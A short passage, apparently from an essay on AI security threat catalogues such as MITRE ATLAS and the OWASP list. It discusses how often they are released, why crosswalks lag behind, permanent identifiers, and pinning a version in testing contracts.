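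Frequent changes also create work for everyone who maps the framework to something else. Leung and colleagues published a comparison of AI threats and insurance policies in June 2026. They describe their threat catalogues as current to May, but they cite the November 2025 version of ATLAS, which has 84 techniques, about 17 fewer than the May release. A new attack therefore reaches readers of a crosswalk only after the framework adds it and the crosswalk is updated. Monthly releases shorten the first delay but can lengthen the second if the crosswalk's maintainers can't update it as often.

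Evidence labels and permanent identifiers ease this trade-off. A publisher can add an attack early as Feasible and raise its level when better evidence appears, without changing the identifier that other documents cite. ATLAS already works this way. OWASP's numbers are ranks, so they can't be permanent, but OWASP could give each risk a second, permanent identifier.

Contracts and audits still need a version that doesn't change during the work. A customer and a testing company can agree on the 2026 OWASP list in September, then check ATLAS for new techniques just before testing starts in December. The list defines what the tester must report on, and the later check can catch attacks that became public in between.
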